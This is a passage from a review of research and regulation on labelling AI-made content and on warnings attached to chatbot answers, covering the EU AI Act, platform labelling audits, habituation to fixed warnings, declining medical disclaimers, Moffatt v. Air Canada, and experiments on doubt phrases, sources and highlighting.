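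More detail in a label doesn't seem to change engagement much. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI-made images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They found the detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the images about equally at all three levels of detail. They engaged more with images on low-stakes subjects than high-stakes ones. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a small effect of detail.

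A fall in likes is not a success for a platform that wants to limit deception. If labels saying that content was made with AI mainly reduce likes for creators whom viewers feel close to, most of the lost likes will come from harmless posts. Losing likes also gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. Research has paid less attention to how creators decide whether to disclose it, as *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out, so nobody knows how many hide it.

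### What EU law requires, and its likely effects

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must do what. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, must mark AI-made images, video, audio and text in a form software can read. They must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

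Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system, are responsible for the visible label. They must disclose that a deepfake was made or manipulated with AI, at the latest when people first encounter it. The act defines deepfakes as AI-made or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places, objects or events and would falsely seem authentic. Deployers must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Lighter rules apply to deepfakes in satire and art.

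The EU postponed only one of these duties, and the extended deadline has now passed. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

Wittenberg and colleagues' results suggest that the label required by Article 50 will slightly lower users' belief in a news post with a misleading deepfake and barely affect whether they share it. The label's wording could matter, because Article 50 covers content that AI has "generated or manipulated", and in the October 2023 experiment "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated".

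Companies and influencers who use realistic AI images can expect fewer likes, especially on emotional posts. Labels on AI text probably won't make a well-supported argument much less persuasive, but they may make readers less likely to believe plain factual reports, including accurate ones.

The people most likely to deceive others with AI content are the least likely to label it. The EU's AI Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, which Rijsbosch and colleagues think could cover a large share of social media users. Platforms that only distribute other people's content do not have to label it under the act either, because they do not count as deployers of AI. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as an optional measure.

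A machine-readable mark has no effect on readers until a platform turns it into a visible label, and platforms often don't. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files carried marks that free tools could detect, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. Since most of the files already had marks, the December deadline alone won't fix the missing labels.

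Labels covered less of the content that users had posted themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues used search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and terms about AI, to collect 10,722 posts, and examined 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes they identified. If each label lowers belief by 0.14 to 0.23 standard deviations, as in the two American experiments, labelling a third of deepfakes would lower average belief in them by only 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Any extra trust in unlabelled images would reduce this effect.

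### China and California

Rijsbosch and colleagues note that China and California also have binding rules on marking AI-made content. China's rules, issued in March 2025, are much broader than the EU's duty to label deepfakes. They require AI services to put visible labels on many kinds of content, including text, and hidden marks in the files. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and add a notice when they find them.

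Because the labels cover so much content, many will appear on posts that are accurate and harmless. The most relevant evidence, the experiment with Weibo-style posts, suggests that readers would trust accurate science posts less. Its more alarming finding, that labels increased trust in false posts, needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Users who see labels constantly may also stop noticing them. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which labels lost some of their effect with repeated exposure.

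California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, applies to images, video and audio but not to text, so it does not cover the written arguments that Gallegos and colleagues studied. Large AI providers must put a hidden disclosure in the files their systems generate and let users add a visible one that is "clear" and "conspicuous". Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that Congress did not pass either of two labelling bills introduced in 2023.

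Because the visible disclosure in California is optional, honest creators are the most likely to use it, and they would get fewer likes, the effect that Carney and colleagues found. Someone who wants a fake picture to pass as real will leave it off. For those pictures, the act can affect what viewers believe only if a platform reads the hidden disclosure and displays a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly remove such marks from files after upload, so a picture that someone downloads and reposts elsewhere may no longer contain the hidden disclosure.

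## Standing warnings on chatbot answers

A standing warning appears with every answer a chatbot gives, so it can't help users work out which answers are wrong. Users probably also stop noticing it because it never changes. In one experiment, a standing warning made people slightly more doubtful of false answers, but there is much less evidence that such warnings lead people to check answers or reject bad advice.

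### What a warning on every answer can tell users

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears below every answer, right or wrong, so it gives a user no new reason to doubt any particular answer, which still has a 5% chance of being wrong.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which any warning should change a user's estimate. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong answers that have the warning, and *r* the share of right answers that have it. Then:

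chance that an answer with the warning is wrong = *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

With a standing warning, *w* and *r* are both 1, so the result is just *p*. The table compares this with an invented targeted warning that appears on 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, for 2,000 answers:

| | Standing warning | Targeted warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the warning | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
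| Right answers with the warning | 1,900 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Chance that an answer with the warning is wrong | 5% | 39% |
| Chance that an answer without the warning is wrong | – | 2% |

Checking takes time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error, while acting on a wrong answer wastes half an hour. At a 5% chance of error, skipping the check wastes 1.5 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes. At a 39% chance, it wastes almost 12 minutes. A user can therefore fully believe a standing warning and still have a good reason not to check.

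A standing warning can still help someone who thought chatbots never make mistakes, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. If a wrong answer would waste two hours, a 5% chance of error wastes six minutes on average, and a user who learns of that risk should check every answer. But "can make mistakes" doesn't give an error rate, and users need to learn only once that errors happen.

The warning may also prompt closer reading, as reminders about accuracy seem to do on social media. Closer reading can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones even when every answer carries the warning, because only the wrong answers contain errors. But readers have to know enough to recognise those errors.

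### Scepticism, verification and reliance

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false answers from AI systems. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and reliance. A user may suspect that an answer needs checking and use it anyway, or reject it without having found an error. Verification can also fail, for example when someone who doubts a chatbot's account of an airline's baggage rules looks them up and misreads the page.

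All 18 studies in the review's main table examine whether users rely on a chatbot's answers, but only six examine whether users check the answers and only two examine whether users doubt them. When a warning does not change reliance, it is therefore usually unclear why. Users may not have doubted the answer, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked and missed the error.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning, so the evidence is limited.

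### More doubt about false answers

The clearest sign that a standing warning can improve people's judgment comes from an experiment with 419 Americans in January 2024. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write one true and two false answers to each of 54 general questions. The subtle false answer changed a detail, for example from "white" to a "pale violet hue". The blatant one had "a brilliant shade of neon green" instead and referred to a secret guarded by space agencies.

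Each participant saw 18 questions, each with one answer. Six answers were true, six subtly false and six blatantly false. For about half the participants, every answer had a warning based on the one ChatGPT used in 2023: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Participants could press buttons to like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5:

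| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but had no measurable effect on ratings of true ones, so discernment improved. This is consistent with users reading more closely. General warnings about misinformation and deepfakes, by contrast, have also lowered trust in true content.

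The improvement was small. Participants recognised 32% of subtly false answers as inaccurate, up from 25%, and 57% of blatantly false answers, up from 48%.

The warning probably worked partly because two-thirds of the answers were false. Participants who read closely would often have found an error. People who use a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will rarely find one, and may soon decide that close reading isn't worth the effort. Nahar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 add the errors on purpose. Mistakes that a newer model makes by accident may be harder to spot, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well people detect errors in current chatbots.

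The warning raised the percentage of answers that participants disliked from 26.6% to 30.8% (p = .019), and the rise came from false answers. It had no detectable effect on likes (p = .18) or shares (p = .80). Nahar and colleagues conclude that the warning did not discourage people from liking and sharing false answers.

That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason as Lim and Perrault's claim that labels don't affect liking. Nahar and colleagues' test results imply that the warning changed dislikes by about 0.23 standard deviations, likes by 0.13 and shares by 0.03, each with a margin of error of about 0.19. These ranges overlap too much to show that the warning affected dislikes more than likes or shares.

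Likes and dislikes also have a different purpose on a chatbot than on a social media post. On ChatGPT they are private feedback that the developer uses to improve the model. Extra dislikes on false answers could therefore make later versions more accurate, even if the users who disliked those answers went on to use them.

### Distrusting AI but accepting its argument

People can lose trust in AI as a source and still accept the claims in a particular AI-written text. For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They chose this topic because people have often heard of it but know little about it.

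In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one about a retiring radio host. Some of those who read the economics article then saw ChatGPT's warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others first read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems produce biased and false statements. All participants rated how much they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

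The standing warning didn't significantly affect participants' trust in AI or the article's influence on their views. The longer explanation lowered trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The published tests imply that the article shifted participants' views by about 0.64 standard deviations and that the warning reduced this shift by about 0.07 standard deviations, with a rough confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.34. The warning may have had no effect, or it may have removed as much as half of the article's influence.

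A second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article that contained invented experts and statistics. This experiment left out the standing warning and compared a longer explanation of AI's failings with a correction shown after the article. The correction stated that some of the article's arguments were misleading and gave some criticisms of trickle-down economics.

| What participants saw with the AI article | Trust in AI | Influence of the article |
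|---|---|---|
| Explanation of AI's failings | Lower | No significant change (p = .071) |
| Correction | No significant change | Lower (p = .008) |
| Both | Lower | Lower, and not measurably above the level of people who never read the article |

The explanation of AI's failings may have had a small effect on the article's influence, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The estimated effect was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the correction, and the difference was not significant.

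Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants became warier but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. A general reason to doubt AI gives readers no fact or counterargument to use. The standing warning is even weaker, because it doesn't explain why AI makes mistakes or what kinds of mistakes to look for.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as an error. Participants rated statements such as the claim that lower taxes for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit everyone, which is partly political opinion. A warning about mistakes may do more when an answer gives a date or a dose that a reader can look up.

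### Accepting or rejecting a chatbot's advice

The most direct test of whether ChatGPT's warning changes decisions found no effect, but it could easily have missed one. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three descriptions of patients, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half the students, chosen at random, also saw the warning displayed prominently. All the students could then change their diagnosis.

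Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and in 15.9% with it (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). That interval corresponds to a rate with the warning of anywhere from about 8% to about 32%. The warning could therefore have halved or doubled the number of changed diagnoses, so the word "fail" in the title is too strong for these data.

Kıyak and colleagues calculated that the students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.15, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully. The average in earlier research on advice was 0.30. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT already had so little credibility with these students that a warning couldn't lower it much further.

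Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to include signs of both conditions, so a student who changed their diagnosis to follow ChatGPT wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The trial therefore couldn't measure whether the warning helped students reject bad advice, only whether it made them take less advice overall.

The warning may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those given the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not given it (p = .059).

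An experiment using harder questions, each with a right answer, gave a more encouraging result. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two photos of jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers controlled the quality of the advice, making it wrong half the time on the logic questions.

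One group saw the same disclaimer after every piece of advice: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", followed by a statement that the AI might lack information about the context. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| | Without disclaimer | With disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
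| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 |

The ratio measures how well people tell good advice from bad. A value of 1 means they followed both equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = .04) without making people reject more of the good advice.

The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio on the jar estimates. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions, and of the 12 tests of this ratio in their results table, only the one for the disclaimer on logic questions was significant. One significant result in 12 at the .05 level could easily be luck. The disclaimer also didn't measurably raise the share of logic questions that people finally got right.

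If the effect is real, differences between the tasks may explain why Kıyak and colleagues found nothing similar. A careful reader can find the flaw in a wrong answer to a logic question, but not in an argument for one of two equally plausible diagnoses. Careful reading also helps less with estimating the number of beans in a photo of a jar, because many of them are out of sight. Bo and colleagues' participants also followed more than half of the wrong advice on the logic questions, which left much more room for improvement. This explanation fits the results, but it was devised after they were known, and nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task.

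### What a fall in trust would cost

A warning that lowers trust in all of a chatbot's answers can lead users to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its first answer was wrong and more accurate when it was right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a warning leads users to reject an extra 10% of answers regardless of quality. They would reject 5 more wrong answers and 95 more right ones.

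The results from Nahar and colleagues and from the logic questions suggest that a standing warning doesn't have to do this. But in both experiments, at least half of the answers or advice was wrong. Experiments with realistic error rates would better show whether people become more careful or just more dismissive.

Future experiments would also need to record whether people check the answers. ChatGPT's warning tells users to "check important info", but Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, and the other three experiments didn't measure checking. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that the instruction makes people check.

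Making users more aware of AI's risks may not change their behaviour. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users tried a browser tool that flagged possible problems in their conversations, such as flattery or invented facts. After two weeks, nearly all of them reported being more aware of AI's risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they behaved. A fixed line of text is unlikely to affect behaviour more than these flags on specific answers did.

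Some users may even find a warning reassuring. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a survey of only 52 people, some of whom took a disclaimer as a sign of the AI's honesty.

### How people stop noticing warnings

Most experiments on chatbot warnings last only minutes, but someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day sees its warning about 300 times a month. People's response to something can weaken as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. The best evidence on habituation to warnings comes from computer security.

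In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed and ranked Android apps on their own phones. The apps came from a store that the researchers ran but presented as independent. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be able to do. Students knew that they should refuse any app that could charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone or sell their browsing data. They also knew that they could lose course credit if they broke this rule too often.

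The students saw almost five of these notices per weekday, and about a third listed one of the four risks. One group always saw the same design, while the other saw notices whose colours, layout or animation kept changing. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who saw the unchanging design refused 55%, compared with 76% of those who saw the varying one.

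The fall may partly reflect students becoming careless after they installed risky apps and nothing bad happened. But both groups had the same experience with the apps, so this doesn't explain why the fall was smaller with the varying design. In a separate five-day experiment, Vance and colleagues measured attention directly with brain scans and eye tracking. Attention to warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight, and it fell less when the design varied.

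Users probably stop noticing a chatbot's warning faster than this. The app store's notices interrupted the download, required a decision and listed different permissions each time, so the students had a reason to keep reading them. ChatGPT's warning does not interrupt users, and its text is always the same.

Doctors have a similar problem with the alerts that appear when they enter a prescription or open a patient's record. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also became less likely to accept reminders as the share of repeated ones rose. About a quarter of reminders, and a third of drug alerts, repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

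When the researchers looked at clinicians' responses to newly introduced alerts, they found no support for the idea that people simply grow numb to any alert over time. They think the problem is that clinicians have to find the useful alerts among many that contain no new information. If so, a warning's content matters as well as how often it appears, and a chatbot's standing warning contains nothing new after the first time a user sees it.

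In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff recalled reading alerts properly at first, then recognising them and assuming they weren't relevant. One said "you just click through them automatically". Some started paying attention again after making a mistake.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer's benefit may not last, and suggest that such disclaimers may best suit new or occasional users. Companies could keep users' attention longer by changing a warning's appearance, as the app store did. But the warning still wouldn't show which answers are wrong, even to a user who notices it every time.

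### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to add warnings such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" to some medical answers. The model writes these warnings as part of the answer, so, unlike an app's fixed notice, they can appear in some answers but not others.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted these disclaimers in answers from models released between 2022 and 2025. In early 2025, they asked each model 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model made clear that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

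| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The rate of disclaimers did fall, but its starting level is uncertain because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. A wrong answer about mixing medicines can be dangerous, so even in 2022 disclaimers were often missing where a patient might have needed them.

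Disclaimers on answers about medical images probably fell less than Sharma and colleagues' headline figure suggests. They report a drop from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But in their results, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 26% of its answers about skin photos, 27% about mammograms and 69% about chest X-rays. Averaging the four 2025 models they tested gives about 10%.

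Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer without a disclaimer could still contain useful caution. Such advice may help a patient more than a statement about what the AI is. They also connected to the models directly instead of using the companies' apps, so their count leaves out any notices the apps display. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the results don't cover chatbots in late 2026.

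Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the disclaimers disappeared. For medical images, more accurate models added fewer disclaimers, but this doesn't prove that greater accuracy was the cause. In O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, suggests that companies may be trying to win users' trust as they compete for customers. This explanation is speculative and assumes that disclaimers noticeably reduce trust, but ChatGPT's warning did not noticeably reduce trust in Spearing and colleagues' experiment.

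Bringing the disclaimers back would address only part of the risk. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Much of the problem therefore arose in how people and models communicated, and a warning that the model may be wrong doesn't help a patient describe symptoms or pick out the important part of a reply.

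### Who has to check the answer

A warning to check important information makes checking the user's responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected a similar expectation that customers do the checking.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

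Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It also found no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ruled that Air Canada had been negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

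The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't mention a standing warning on the chatbot, so it doesn't settle whether one would have protected the airline. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, and a company could argue that a clear warning makes reliance less reasonable. But the answer included a link to the correct policy, and Air Canada still lost. Blanchard and colleagues take the case as a sign that disclosing the risk of error gives organisations only limited legal protection. The ruling may not apply to every AI system, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

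Courts have held professional users responsible for checking AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe rulings in the United States and Canada against lawyers who filed documents with citations that AI had invented. The judges treated these filings as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. By 14 May 2026, a public database cited in the review listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. The count can't show how often lawyers ignore warnings, because nobody knows how many used AI and checked its work. But false citations still reached the courts even though these users had strong reasons to check.

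## Warnings tied to particular answers

A warning shown only with doubtful answers gives users a reason to check those answers rather than others. In experiments, expressions of doubt, highlighting and links to sources all led people to accept fewer wrong answers. However, people still accepted many wrong answers, and some of these designs also led them to reject right ones.

The designs differ in how much a developer has to know about the system's errors:

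| Design | What the user sees | Information it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase of doubt | "I'm not sure, but..." | Which answers are likely to be wrong |
| Highlighting | Doubtful words or numbers in colour | Which parts of an answer are likely to be wrong |
| Sources | Links to web pages | Which pages bear on the answer |
| Failure description | A note on the kinds of question the system gets wrong | Where the system failed in tests |
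| Answering first | The question, then the AI's answer | Nothing about errors |

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers opened with a phrase of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

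| Group | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person phrases made a significant difference compared with answers that expressed no doubt. But agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the first-person and impersonal phrases, so the experiment is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

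Phrases of doubt in the AI's answers reduced overreliance but did not end it. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 64.7% of the time if they never saw its answers, 33.0% if they saw them with no phrase of doubt, and 52.0% if the wrong answer had a first-person phrase of doubt. One reason for the remaining gap is that people with an AI answer reported searching for themselves on only about 19% of questions, compared with 93% for people without one. A first-person phrase raised the rate of searching from 23% to 34%.

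Kim and colleagues placed the phrases of doubt at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants still benefited, because the AI was wrong half the time and extra checking often helped. In the first-person group, a phrase raised accuracy by 8.4 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 points on right ones. At those rates, randomly placed phrases would make users less accurate overall if the AI were wrong less than about 26% of the time. The estimates are imprecise, but a chatbot that is usually right would need to show phrases of doubt mostly on wrong answers.

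On social media, a label on one false post can make unlabelled posts seem truer. There was no clear sign of this effect in this study. Participants agreed with 79.5% of the unmarked answers in the first-person group and 84.7% in the impersonal group, compared with 80.9% among people who saw no phrases. However, people who saw the first-person version were less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 among those who saw no phrases.

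### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both features with 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave the right answer to half of them. The table shows how often participants' own final answers were correct:

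| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. Chatbots rarely give an answer without an explanation, so the more realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources to an explanation raised people's accuracy by 5.9 points when Theta was wrong and 1.7 points when it was right.

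A company could also show only the sources, without the explanation. That would help users reject wrong answers but make them doubt more of the right ones. On these figures, the change would do more good than harm only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. A chatbot that links to pages containing its mistake would give users false confirmation. Sources also help less if people don't open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because careful people may click more.

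Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. The contradictions arose by chance in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. It would only have to compare the statements in an answer with each other, not determine which was true.

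People probably accept wrong answers less often in daily life than they did in this experiment. The researchers chose questions that most people in a trial run had got wrong, and participants accepted Theta's bare answers more often when those answers were wrong (78.2%) than when they were right (67.2%). The comparisons between designs are more reliable than the percentages.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

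Highlighting can show users which part of an answer to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* by asking participants to decide which of two sports utility vehicles had more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment, with 90 people, had no highlighting. An AI search tool roughly halved the time per comparison, from 3.4 minutes with an ordinary search engine to 1.6. But on a comparison where the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space, only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked for it again.

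In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool, and some saw the measurements in its answers highlighted in colour. A number appeared in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when generating the text. One group also saw the other numbers in green. On the car comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

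The improvement came mostly from people who asked follow-up questions. Among participants with highlighting who requested the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was reliable, and 15 of 31 did so when it was not. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so whether or not the answer was reliable.

To make the highlighting work well, Spatharioti and colleagues gave the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first query in the last comparison. Red highlighting therefore tended to mark real errors, and asking again produced the right figure. The experiment shows that people will act on reliable highlighting, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can highlight its errors reliably.

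Highlighting did less when Bo and colleagues added it to GPT-4o's advice on logic questions. Their version coloured any word with a low probability, whether or not the word mattered to the argument. Another group saw only hints, which supported an answer without stating it. Here are the results alongside those for the fixed disclaimer, for advice that differed from the participant's first answer:

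| Aid | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Hints | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and hints both significantly reduced the use of wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced the use of right advice, although those reductions were not significant. If the estimates for highlighting are correct and 50 of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, highlighting would stop people from following 9 wrong pieces and 133 right ones.

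The researchers compared each aid only with no aid, so the disclaimer's significant benefit doesn't show that it works better than highlighting.

The two highlighting experiments also differed in how participants could check an answer they doubted. People comparing cars could ask for a number again, but people answering logic questions had to judge the argument without other sources, and a coloured word gave them little help. Those who saw highlighting gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

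On the jar estimates, hints also made people finish the AI's calculation themselves, which nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. With hints, the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%.

### Describing failures and answering first

A developer who can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong may still know what kinds of question the system gets wrong most often. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 2% of all questions but on 20% of those about drug interactions. Users would learn far more from a warning on its answers about drug interactions than from a general warning about mistakes.

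Cabrera and colleagues (2023) propose in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* that such notes should be short, cover common or serious failures, and help people decide whether to rely on the AI and what to do instead. Blanchard and colleagues report that the notes helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. In their review, they found no experiment that compared risky and less risky topics, so it remains unclear how much the topic itself prompts people to check.

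Descriptions of AI models' failures can go out of date quickly. For the experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, the researchers wanted to reuse questions that AI models with web search had recently answered badly. They found newer models could answer most of them, so they kept one and wrote five new ones. A note based on the older failures would have prompted users to check answers that were now usually right.

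Making users answer before they see the AI's advice requires no information about errors. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, based on an experiment on nutrition decisions that Blanchard and colleagues include in their review.

Having users answer before they see the AI's advice is not a complete solution. All of Bo and colleagues' participants did this, and those without any other aid still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. It also takes time on every question, including those the AI gets right, and it suits only questions that people can attempt. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, for example, usually has no answer of their own to give first.

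### From doubt to checking

A warning can make people check an answer and still leave them with the wrong one. *The Decision to Verify* recorded what people do when they can easily check a chatbot's answers, though it tested no warnings. 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right about half the time. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

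Most participants (87%) checked answers in at least one way, but some of them only sent another message to the same chatbot. About 72% opened an outside page. Whether people checked depended more on their habits than on the question. Eighty-two people used ordinary web pages (not counting AI tools) as a source for all six questions, and 63 used them for none. People were not measurably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, which is the problem a targeted warning is supposed to solve.

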